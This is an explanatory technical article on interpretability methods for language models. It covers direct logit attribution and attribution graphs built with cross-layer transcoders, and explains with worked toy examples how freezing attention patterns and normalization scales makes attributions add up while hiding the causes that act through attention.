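# Frozen attention patterns and normalization scales in attribution graphs and direct logit attribution

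## What do direct logit attribution and attribution graphs measure?

Direct logit attribution and attribution graphs are methods for explaining why a language model favored one continuation of a text over others. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computations of neural networks in terms people can follow. Direct logit attribution splits the score the model gave to one possible next word into contributions from different parts of the model. An attribution graph traces contributions further back, through intermediate steps to the words of the prompt. In both methods, the contributions add up to the total because the researcher holds some quantities fixed at the values they took on that prompt. Which quantities are held fixed depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

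### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. A stack of layers transforms these vectors. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

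Both attribution methods rest on a description of this architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. No layer overwrites the stream, although a layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative. The final vector at a position is therefore a sum, with one term for the embedding $e$ and one for the output $c$ of each component:

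$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{c} c$$

Two kinds of layer do the writing. Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. For a position $i$, a head first computes the attention pattern, a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over position $i$ and the positions before it. The weights sum to one. It then takes the vectors $x_j$ at those positions, multiplies them by two learned matrices, and adds them up in the proportions that the pattern dictates:

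$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The attention pattern comes from two other matrices. The head scores each pair of positions by $x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$ and applies softmax to the scores. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the query-key (QK) circuit and the part that transports content the output-value (OV) circuit. Their central observation about attention is that the QK circuit, which determines where a head reads, is separable from the OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. They suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice, recording all attention patterns on the first run and reusing them on the second. In their simplified attention-only models, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

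The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. The entries of the vector between the two matrices are the neurons. MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they remain nonlinear even when the attention patterns are fixed.

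Before any layer reads the residual stream, and once more before the output, the model normalizes the vector. In the common variant LayerNorm, for a vector of $d$ entries with mean $\bar{x}$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, a variant found in many newer models, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are fixed linear operations, so one can apply them to each part of a sum separately and fold them into the next matrix. Dividing by the normalization scale $\sigma(x)$ is not a fixed linear operation, because the model recomputes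 $\sigma(x)$ for each input.

Last comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying the normalized final vector by it yields the logits.

### Direct logit attribution

Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, one can ask how much each term of the sum added to a given logit. Let $u_t$ be the row of the unembedding for token $t$, with $\gamma$ and the mean subtraction folded in. The direct logit attribution (DLA) of a component with output $c$ at the last position is then

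$$\mathrm{DLA}_c(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot c}{\sigma(x_{\text{final}})}$$

The scale in the denominator is the same for every component, and the model computes it from the whole final vector on this prompt. The attributions of the embedding and all components sum to the logit of $t$, apart from a constant that comes from $\beta$ and does not depend on the prompt. A component can be anything that writes to the residual stream, such as a head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron.

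The idea grew out of *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. He took vectors from the middle of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and multiplied them by the output matrix as if the model had stopped there. In the 48-layer version he mainly discusses, this turns a vector of 1,600 entries into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. He called the method the logit lens. The middle layers gave sensible guesses that later layers refined. For a passage beginning "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", and the model settled on "oregressive" only in later layers. When the right answer was a copy of the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the text, it appeared only in the very last layers.

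The logit lens decodes the residual stream, the running sum of what heads and neurons wrote, at an intermediate layer. Elhage and colleagues describe their approach as similar, except that they look at the individual parts of the sum. For a head in a two-layer model reading the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they computed the "logit effect", which is the head's output multiplied by the unembedding row of the token that came next. This is direct logit attribution (DLA) without the normalization. The logit lens and DLA also differ slightly in how they normalize. The logit lens normalizes each intermediate vector by its own scale, whereas DLA uses the final scale throughout, so DLA values from different layers are parts of the same sum, unlike logit-lens readings.

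*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and links this to drift in how models represent the same thing from layer to layer. This problem affects DLA less, because a DLA value is an actual term of the final sum whatever layer it came from. But if an early component writes mainly for later layers, its dot product with the unembedding may be incidental and reveal little about what the component does.

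DLA measures only direct contributions. A head that affects the logits almost entirely through later layers can have a DLA near zero and still be indispensable. And when DLA attributes much of a logit to the MLP in layer 20, for example, it doesn't show what in the prompt caused that MLP's output. Attribution graphs are meant to show this.

### Features and transcoders

Tracing an output back through MLPs requires interpretable units, and neurons are poor candidates because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues considered their lack of progress on MLPs the main weakness of their work.

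Dictionary methods can avoid this problem by learning a large set of directions, called features, of which only a few are active on any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, learns features that reconstruct a vector inside the model. These features describe what the model represents at one point, but not how an MLP turns its input features into output features.

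A transcoder closes this gap. It is a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. When transcoders replace the MLP layers, the influence of one feature on a later one is the product of a term that depends on the input and a term that depends only on the weights.

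The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced into this kind of analysis in *Circuit Tracing*, goes a step further. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

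$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU takes a feature's pre-activation and returns it unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, or returns zero otherwise. Training penalizes squared reconstruction error and the amount of feature activity. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic product model, had 30 million, with 235 active.

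CLTs write across layers mostly to make the graph easier to read. Models often amplify the same concept over many layers, and ordinary per-layer transcoders show each stage as a separate step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into first-layer features. They acknowledge that if the model builds up "Copenhagen" gradually, the shorter path misdescribes it.

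### From replacement model to attribution graph

A *replacement model* substitutes a trained CLT's reconstruction for the output of every MLP, while attention runs as usual. It is not yet accurate enough to explain the original model. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, because small errors in early layers compound.

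Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for a single prompt. It keeps the CLT features but takes its attention patterns and normalization scales from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token position, it also adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. All its activations and logits then exactly match the original model's on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Because the match is guaranteed by construction, it is not evidence that the two models arrive at their answers in the same way.

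The attribution graph is a map of this local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- active features, each at a particular token position
- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens
- error nodes, which hold the differences just described
- output logits, for the most likely next tokens

An edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times the strength of the connection. The connection strength $w_{s \to t}$ sums over every route from the vectors that $s$ writes to the vector with which $t$ reads. A route can stay in the residual stream at one position or move between positions through a head's OV circuit, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight. The sum excludes routes through other features, because the graph represents those as sequences of edges.

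An edge into a logit node is much like a DLA value, but for a feature instead of a head or an MLP. The main difference is that the edge also includes the part of the feature's effect that attention heads carry to the last position, which DLA would attribute to those heads. An edge into another feature is calculated the same way, with the target feature's encoder vector in place of the unembedding row.

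The full graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning step ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect, and drops the lowest-ranked ones. With the default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained.

### How the model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt about an invented organization. They gave the 18-layer model "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", which is a single token for this model. The graph explains that token's logit.

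The graph, read backwards from the output, starts with a group of "say DAG" features at the last position, which raise the logit of "DAG" and little else. These get input from features that promote one letter in its proper place, such as an A in the middle, and from features that promote a pair, such as "DA" followed by something. Those in turn get input from features at the positions of the words. Three of these word features, for instance, are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and the three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one "supernode".

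That gives three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which meet at "say DAG". The edge from "Digital" to the "say D" features starts at the word "Digital" and ends at the last position of the prompt, so only attention can connect the two. The edge means that heads at the last position read from "Digital" and their OV circuits turned that information into something the "say D" features respond to. Each word group also has an edge straight to the logit, which represents content that heads carried to the last position and that the unembedding read with no other feature in between.

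Two more groups of features contribute to "DAG". One group represents being inside an acronym. The other represents an N at the start of an acronym, which fits the prompt, since it already supplies the first letter. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, probably because it affects where attention heads attend.

The method computes the edge weights from the local replacement model, but researchers choose the labels and supernodes using their own judgment. Ameisen and colleagues say that none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was adequate.

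Other groups have since built such graphs for open models. In a review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe one for Google's Gemma-2-2B on the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". "Texas" features lead to "say Austin" features, while other paths run from Dallas to Austin without passing through "Texas". The reviewers call these graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model added 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds in general.

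A trace of this kind also depends on three things that the researcher copies from the original run and holds fixed. In the graph for "DAG", the attention patterns are frozen, so the share of attention that the last position gives to "Digital" is a fixed number whose causes the graph leaves out. The normalization scales are also frozen, at every layer and at the output. The error nodes are constants, which send edges to later nodes but receive none. DLA needs only the final normalization scale, because it takes each component's output as given.

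## How does freezing make the contributions add up, and what does each number mean?

When a function is linear, its output for a sum of inputs equals the sum of its outputs for each input alone, so the total splits exactly into contributions. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix, so both are linear, but attention, normalization and the MLPs aren't. To get contributions that add up, a researcher has to replace each of these nonlinear parts with a linear operation that gives the same result on the prompt being studied.

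### Removing the nonlinear steps

Attention is nonlinear even before the softmax. A head's score for a pair of positions is a product of something read at one position and something read at the other, so doubling both quadruples the score. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, call the QK circuit bilinear because it is linear in either input while the other stays fixed. The softmax then makes each position's weight depend on the other positions' scores, because the weights have to sum to one. The head multiplies these weights by the vectors it copies, so a feature that affects both enters the output twice. Freezing the weights at their values from the original run removes these nonlinearities, because only the linear OV circuit is left.

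In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues freeze the attention pattern because earlier features can act through the QK circuit in very nonlinear ways. They acknowledge that this hides how much a feature contributes to where a head attends, but argue that the OV circuit is highly informative even by itself.

Normalization fails the test for a simpler reason. Doubling a vector also doubles its normalization scale, so the normalized result doesn't change (ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$). When the scale is frozen, dividing by it multiplies the vector by a constant. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate that constant by comparing the vector's length before and after normalization.

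The MLPs need a more elaborate approach because their neurons are nonlinear. ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Separate inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs that add up to 1, but their combined input is 0, which gives 0. A transcoder bypasses these neurons, leaving nonlinearity only inside its own features. Its error enters as a constant vector. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, points out that an edge from an error node has no factor that varies with the input, so each error node contributes a single fixed number.

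In software, freezing means applying a stop-gradient, which passes a value on unchanged but makes the derivative calculation treat it as a constant. This changes the derivatives but not the model's output.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, checked numerically that this works for whole models, without any transcoders. Many current models have gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors entry by entry. Golden put stop-gradients on one of these vectors, on the attention patterns and on the normalization scales, then computed the matrix of derivatives of the final vector with respect to each token embedding. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying each matrix by its embedding and adding up the results reproduced the true output with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision, for models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma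 3 families. Without the stop-gradients, the derivatives did not reproduce the output. The match holds only at the exact input for which Golden computed the matrices.

Contributions that add up exactly don't show that the credit went to the right place. Suppose an output is the product $uv$, and both factors depend on the input. Freezing $u$ makes the output linear in $v$ and gives all the credit to whatever produced $v$, while freezing $v$ gives all the credit to whatever produced $u$. The contributions add up exactly in both cases, even though the credit is assigned completely differently. Gated MLPs and attention heads both compute products of this kind.

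### The edge formula

An edge of an attribution graph joins a source feature $s$, at token position $c_s$ and layer $\ell_s$, to a target feature $t$ at position $c_t$ and a later layer $\ell_t$. Let $a_s$ be the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ the vector that it writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $r_t$ the vector with which the target reads the residual stream. The edge weight that Ameisen and colleagues define is then

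$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} r_t^{T}\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(c_s,\ell) \to (c_t,\ell_t)}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

The formula sums over $\ell$ because a cross-layer transcoder feature writes at several layers. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream at the target's position and layer with respect to the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$. The triangle marks the stop-gradients on attention patterns, normalization scales and MLP outputs. Stopping the gradient at MLP outputs excludes effects that pass through other features. Everything between source and target is linear here, so the Jacobian is exact for changes of any size, including the removal of the source, whereas a Jacobian normally describes only very small changes.

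Written out, the Jacobian is a sum over all the paths that the edge covers, with one matrix for each layer that a path crosses:

$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p} \pi_{p,n} \cdots \pi_{p,2}\, \pi_{p,1}, \qquad \pi = \begin{cases} I & \text{residual step} \\[4pt] \dfrac{A^{h}_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h} & \text{head } h \text{ from position } j \text{ to } i \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ runs over all paths from source to target, $n$ is the number of layers between them, $I$ is the identity matrix, $A^h_{ij}$ is the recorded attention weight and $\sigma_j$ is the recorded normalization scale at position $j$ before that layer. Ameisen and colleagues leave this scale implicit in their expansion. The target's reading vector $r_t$ includes the scale in front of the target's layer. In the acronym example, one path from "Digital" moves to the last position at an early layer and stays there. Another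 stays at "Digital" for a few layers before moving, and a third goes through "Analytics" first.

There are far too many paths to list. With 12 heads per layer, ten layers allow $13^{10}$ sequences of steps, about 138 billion, before one even counts the choice of positions. A backward pass, the routine that calculates derivatives when a model is trained, adds them all up at once. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for the Qwen-3 family of open models, describes the procedure for one target:

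1. Take the vector with which the target reads. For a logit, this is the unembedding row minus the average of all rows.
2. Insert it as a gradient at the place where the target reads, and run the backward pass with the stop-gradients in place.
3. At each earlier node, take the dot product of the gradient that arrives there with the vector that the node wrote.

One backward pass yields every edge into that target. Subtracting the average row removes credit for raising all logits equally, since doing so doesn't change the probabilities. To save memory, the procedure repeats the pass only for the most influential features, up to 7,500. Building the whole graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

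The derivation works for any final target that is a fixed linear function of the residual stream, not only a logit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) uses the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. Its graphs show how the concept became detectable, even on prompts where the model's next token doesn't express it.

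### Percentages above one hundred

The edges into a target sum to its preactivation, the value a feature has before its threshold is applied. Learned constants, where a model has them, count as additional sources. Contributions can be negative, in which case the positive ones add up to more than the total, so the edges can't be read as shares of a whole.

In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside square brackets, using strings such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A feature for the opening bracket supplied 104.1% of its activation at the "1" tokens, 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". At "3", one bracket has already closed, and a feature for the closing bracket makes a negative contribution. The 314.2% is correct, but it measures the opening bracket's contribution relative to the activation that remains after the closing bracket has cancelled most of that contribution.

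### The threshold that remains

With everything else frozen, a feature's preactivation is a linear function of its inputs, but its activation is not. Ameisen and colleagues make this distinction, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the activation itself as linear in the earlier nodes.

For example, suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.2 and receives two inputs, 1.0 and 0.5. Its preactivation is 1.5, which exceeds the threshold, so its activation is also 1.5. The smaller input's attribution is 0.5, but removing that input leaves a preactivation of 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls from 1.5 to 0.

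Some transcoders keep only the $k$ features with the highest preactivations, so a feature can also drop out because another feature's preactivation rose. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore derives linearity for image models with such transcoders only under the condition that the set of features selected for the analyzed input stays fixed. *DifFRACT* calls this a fixed-active-set assumption.

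The assumption is harmless when the aim is to divide up the target's activation on the original run. Ge and colleagues prove that the attributions of all leaf nodes (nodes without incoming edges) sum exactly to that activation, however many features lie in between. The proof works because an active ReLU feature outputs its preactivation unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero. But the theorem doesn't cover removing a source, which can switch later features on or off, and Ge and colleagues note that indirect effects in their graphs need not be linear.

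### A toy attention head

A small example shows the effect of freezing the attention pattern. Suppose an attention head at position 2 can read from positions 1 and 2. Position 2 has a query feature of strength 1. Position 1 has a key feature of strength 2 and a value feature of strength 3. The score for position 1 is the query times the key, or 1 × 2 = 2. Position 2 has a score of 0 and a value of 0.

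The softmax turns the scores into weights of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$ for position 1 and 0.119 for position 2. If the logit is simply the head's output, with no normalization, it comes to

$$0.881 \times 3 + 0.119 \times 0 = 2.64$$

With the pattern frozen, the logit is 0.881 times the value feature, so the value feature gets the whole 2.64 and the query and key features get nothing. We can compare this with removing one feature at a time and letting the head recompute its attention. Without the value feature, there is nothing to copy and the logit falls to 0. Without the query feature, the score for position 1 is 0, both positions get a weight of 0.5, and the logit falls to 1.5. Removing the key feature has the same effect, because the score is the product of the query and key features.

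| Feature | Frozen attribution | Fall in the logit when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Query | 0 | 1.14 |
| Key | 0 | 1.14 |
| Sum | 2.64 | 4.93 |

The removal effects add up to almost twice the logit being explained. Each is correct, but they overlap because part of the logit depends on the query, key and value features all being present, and each removal effect includes all of that part. Removing the query and key features together lowers the logit by 1.14, the same as removing either alone. Removal effects therefore need not add up to the logit, and a method whose numbers always do must be measuring something other than removal effects. For the value feature, the frozen attribution happens to equal the removal effect. For the query and key features, it is zero, even though they raised the logit by more than a third of its final value.

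### Direct and total effects

The theory of causal inference has a name for what a frozen attribution measures. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, defines the controlled direct effect of a cause $X$ on an outcome $Y$ in a particular situation $u$ as

$$\mathrm{CDE}_z(x, x^*; Y, u) = Y_{xz}(u) - Y_{x^*z}(u)$$

The first term is the value $Y$ takes when we set $X$ to $x$ and everything else that feeds into $Y$ to $z$. The second is its value when we set $X$ to $x^*$ instead and keep the rest at $z$. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), the epidemiologist Robins considered such contrasts in 1986, before this notation existed. The review adds that different notions of a direct effect all concern what would happen if one cause changed and another "remained unchanged", but differ in what "unchanged" means.

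For an edge of an attribution graph, the situation $u$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the target's preactivation or logit. The source goes from its actual activation $x$ to $x^* = 0$. Everything else that feeds into the target, including the attention patterns, normalization scales, errors and other features, stays at its value $z$ from the original run. An edge weight of 2.64 means that $Y$ would fall by 2.64 if the source were set to zero and everything else stayed fixed. This comparison is a little artificial for a token embedding, since no ordinary token has an embedding of zero.

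The total effect of removing a source is the change in the output when the rest of the model is free to respond. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablations, defines the direct effect the same way, except that the change can travel only along the direct path from component to output, rather than along any path.

Freezing a quantity removes part of a feature's effect if the feature influences that quantity. A feature at the tenth token can't affect attention at the fifth, because information in a language model doesn't flow from later tokens to earlier ones, so freezing that attention takes nothing away from the feature's effect. But in later layers, at its own position and the ones after it, a feature can alter the scores that determine attention patterns. It also changes the length of the residual stream and hence the normalization scale, and it changes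 the input of later MLPs and hence the part of their output that the transcoder misses. Freezing cuts each of these causal paths. Pearl makes the general point that holding the other factors fixed severs every causal path from $X$ to $Y$ except the direct link.

A small change to the toy head shows the effect of the cut. Suppose position 2 has a value of 1, and a single source at position 1 supplies both the key and the value, as a feature for the word "Digital" might if it both attracted attention and provided the content to copy. The logit is now $0.881 \times 3 + 0.119 \times 1 = 2.76$, and the frozen attribution of the source is still 2.64. If the source is removed, though, the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, position 2 contributes 0.5 instead of 0.12, and the logit falls only to 0.5. The total effect is 2.26, which is less than the frozen attribution because removing the source shifts some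 attention to position 2.

With a value of 8 at position 2, the signs come apart. The logit is 3.60 with the source and 4.00 without it, so on balance the source lowered the logit, yet its frozen attribution is still +2.64. Pearl discusses a medical case with the same structure, a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, so by preventing pregnancies the pill protects against the condition that it may directly cause. The direct effect is real and is often what a researcher wants to know. It just doesn't predict what would happen if women stopped taking the pill. (Somewhere between a value of 1 and a value of 8 the two effects cancel, which raises the separate question of whether the source was an actual cause at all.)

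Adding a separately measured effect through attention to the frozen number doesn't always give the total effect. In the version with a value of 1, keeping the source's content but changing the pattern to the one the head would have without the source lowers the logit from 2.76 to 2.00, so the indirect effect is 0.76. Adding this to the direct effect of 2.64 gives 3.40, well above the total effect of 2.26. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects sum to the total in linear models. In nonlinear models, one of them has to be measured using the reverse change. Here, restoring the pattern after the content has been removed lowers the logit by 0.38, and the total is $2.64 - 0.38 = 2.26$.

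For the same reason, the direct effect depends on the run that supplies the frozen values. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works for that patient only in the presence of aspirin. The drug has no effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it does have an effect if aspirin is held at a positive dose. In the original toy head, the value feature's direct effect is 2.64 with the pattern from the actual run, but 1.5 with the pattern from a run that lacked the query feature. An attribution graph always takes its patterns from the run it explains, so its numbers measure what a source contributed given the attention patterns in that run.

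Researchers who intervene on models also have to choose the background against which they measure a component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) distinguishes two ways of swapping activations between a clean and a corrupted run of a model. "Noising" puts corrupted activations into the clean run, so the clean run is the background, and "denoising" does the reverse.

When influence passes through several features in a row, Pearl's path-specific effect fits better than the controlled direct effect, because the features in between have to change for the influence to get through. In a path-specific effect, a change travels along a chosen set of paths while every other connection keeps its original value. The attribution of a token to a logit, summed over all its paths through the graph, equals a path-specific effect in which the connections through query-key circuits, normalization scales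 and errors keep their original values. The equality is exact if removing the token doesn't push any feature across its threshold.

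## Which causes disappear when attention patterns are frozen?

A feature can alter what an attention head writes by changing the content at the positions the head reads from, or by changing how much the head reads from each of them. Attribution with frozen attention patterns includes only the change in content. For a single head at a single position, let $a_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$ (not a feature activation here), and let the value $v_j$ be the vector the head would write if it attended only to position $j$. The head's output is the weighted average $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$.

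### Three parts of a change

Suppose we remove a feature and let the model respond, so that each weight changes by $\Delta a_j$ and each value by $\Delta v_j$. Multiplying out the new weights and values and subtracting the old output gives

$$\Delta o = \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{new content, old pattern}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j}_{\text{old content, new pattern}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{product of both changes}}$$

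This split is exact for changes of any size. Freezing the pattern sets every $\Delta a_j$ to zero, which leaves only the first term.

In the toy head whose source supplied both the key and the value, with a value of 1 at the other position, removing the source changes the output by −2.26, the sum of −2.64, −0.76 and a product term of +1.14. The product term is positive because the first two terms count the same loss twice, since moving attention away from position 1 loses nothing there once its content has been removed.

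### How much one score matters

The weights change because the scores change. If the score $s_j$ of position $j$ rises slightly, the softmax raises that position's weight at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ at the rate $a_j a_k$. The output therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1-a_j)\,v_j - \sum_{k \neq j} a_j a_k v_k = a_j\Big(v_j - \sum_k a_k v_k\Big) = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

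Raising the attention score for position $j$ moves the output $o$ towards that position's value $v_j$, in proportion to the attention $a_j$ the position already gets and to the distance between $v_j$ and $o$. A later feature or logit that reads the output with a vector $r$ changes at the rate $a_j(r \cdot v_j - r \cdot o)$, so only the difference between $v_j$ and $o$ along $r$ affects it.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this formula for the training loss, where it means that gradient descent shifts attention towards positions whose values reduce the loss more than average. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this difference from the average an "advantage", a term from reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) considers a design that mixes several sources with softmax weights.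 It shows that the full derivative with respect to a source that supplies both a value and a score is the sum of a direct value term and a "routing feedback" term, which contains the same difference from the average. A stop-gradient on the weights removes the routing feedback term and leaves the value term unchanged.

A feature at the query position can change many attention scores at once. The summed effect of these changes on the head's output is the attention-weighted covariance between the score changes and the values, so a feature that raises all the scores equally leaves the output unchanged.

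The derivative is accurate only for tiny changes in the score and can be far off for larger ones. In the original toy head, position 1 has a score of 2, and the sensitivity is $0.881 \times (3 - 2.64) = 0.32$ per unit of score. That predicts a fall of 0.63 if the score drops to 0, but the logit actually falls by 1.14. With a score of 10 instead of 2, the head attends almost entirely to position 1, so its output nearly equals the value there and the sensitivity is about 0.0001. Yet dropping the score to 0 would still halve the logit, from 3.0 to 1.5. A sensitivity near zero can therefore mean either that the pattern is irrelevant or that the head attends so heavily to one position that small changes in the score have almost no effect.

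For a change of any size to a single score, the exact result is

$$\Delta o = \Delta a_j\,(v_j - m_j)$$

where $m_j$ is the average value at the other positions, weighted by the attention they get.

### When the omission is harmless

The change is small if either factor is small. The second factor is small when the positions carry similar content, at least along the direction that affects the later feature or logit. If a text repeats the word "Digital" several times and only its first letter matters for the output, it makes little difference which copy a head attends to.

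The first factor is small when the pattern hardly depends on the features under study. Some heads attend mainly by position, for instance to the previous token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that rotary embeddings, a common way of encoding token order, bring positional information into the attention scores but not into the residual stream. No feature supplies that information, so freezing its effect on the pattern takes no credit away from any feature.

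When neither condition holds, the omitted causes can be the whole explanation. This happens when different positions hold different candidate answers and features determine which one the head reads. The QK circuit then selects the answer, and the OV circuit does little more than copy it.

Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on prompts where attention was not central to the computation. They also found "many cases" where freezing made the graphs "essentially useless", but they don't say how many prompts they tried or how many failed. Their successful case studies are therefore weak evidence of how often the method would work on a randomly chosen prompt.

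### Sally, 1945 and "National"

The simplest failure they report is on the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Small attention-only models solve this kind of task with an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues had already described. An earlier head copies information about the preceding word, "Aunt", to the position of "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Sally" and copy it.

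The attribution graph for Haiku has edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, since the model did copy the name, but they show only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. The graph omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is arguably a step backwards, because older methods could explain induction.

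Freezing can remove nodes from the explanation as well as edges. Suppose a feature at "Sally" represents that the previous word was "Aunt", and it affects the output only by drawing attention to "Sally". In the local replacement model, no path leads from this feature to the logit, so its influence is zero and the pruning step drops it. The pruning step also drops a feature at the second "Aunt" if it affects only the head's query. If the text had also mentioned an Uncle Bob, changing the last word to "Uncle" would probably change the answer to "Bob", but a frozen graph could attribute none of that choice to the last word.

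Induction is understood well enough that a researcher can guess the missing part, but this is harder for the second failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. In the graph, that answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" and is active on the correct option. The letter "B" also contributes through a direct path, and some of the influence passes through "say B" features.

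Nothing in this graph explains how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. With the options in a different order, one would expect a graph of the same shape that leads to a different letter. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find three features that respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions, and interventions confirmed that these features matter. They suggested that a head at the end of the prompt looks for a "correct answer" feature and copies the letter associated with it, but they called much of this conjecture. An alternative they mention is that the model tags each letter and its option with a shared marker, and uses the marker to attend straight back to "B". (Kamath and colleagues later traced the attention to "correct answer" features, and in the Sally prompt to features for the names of aunts and uncles.)

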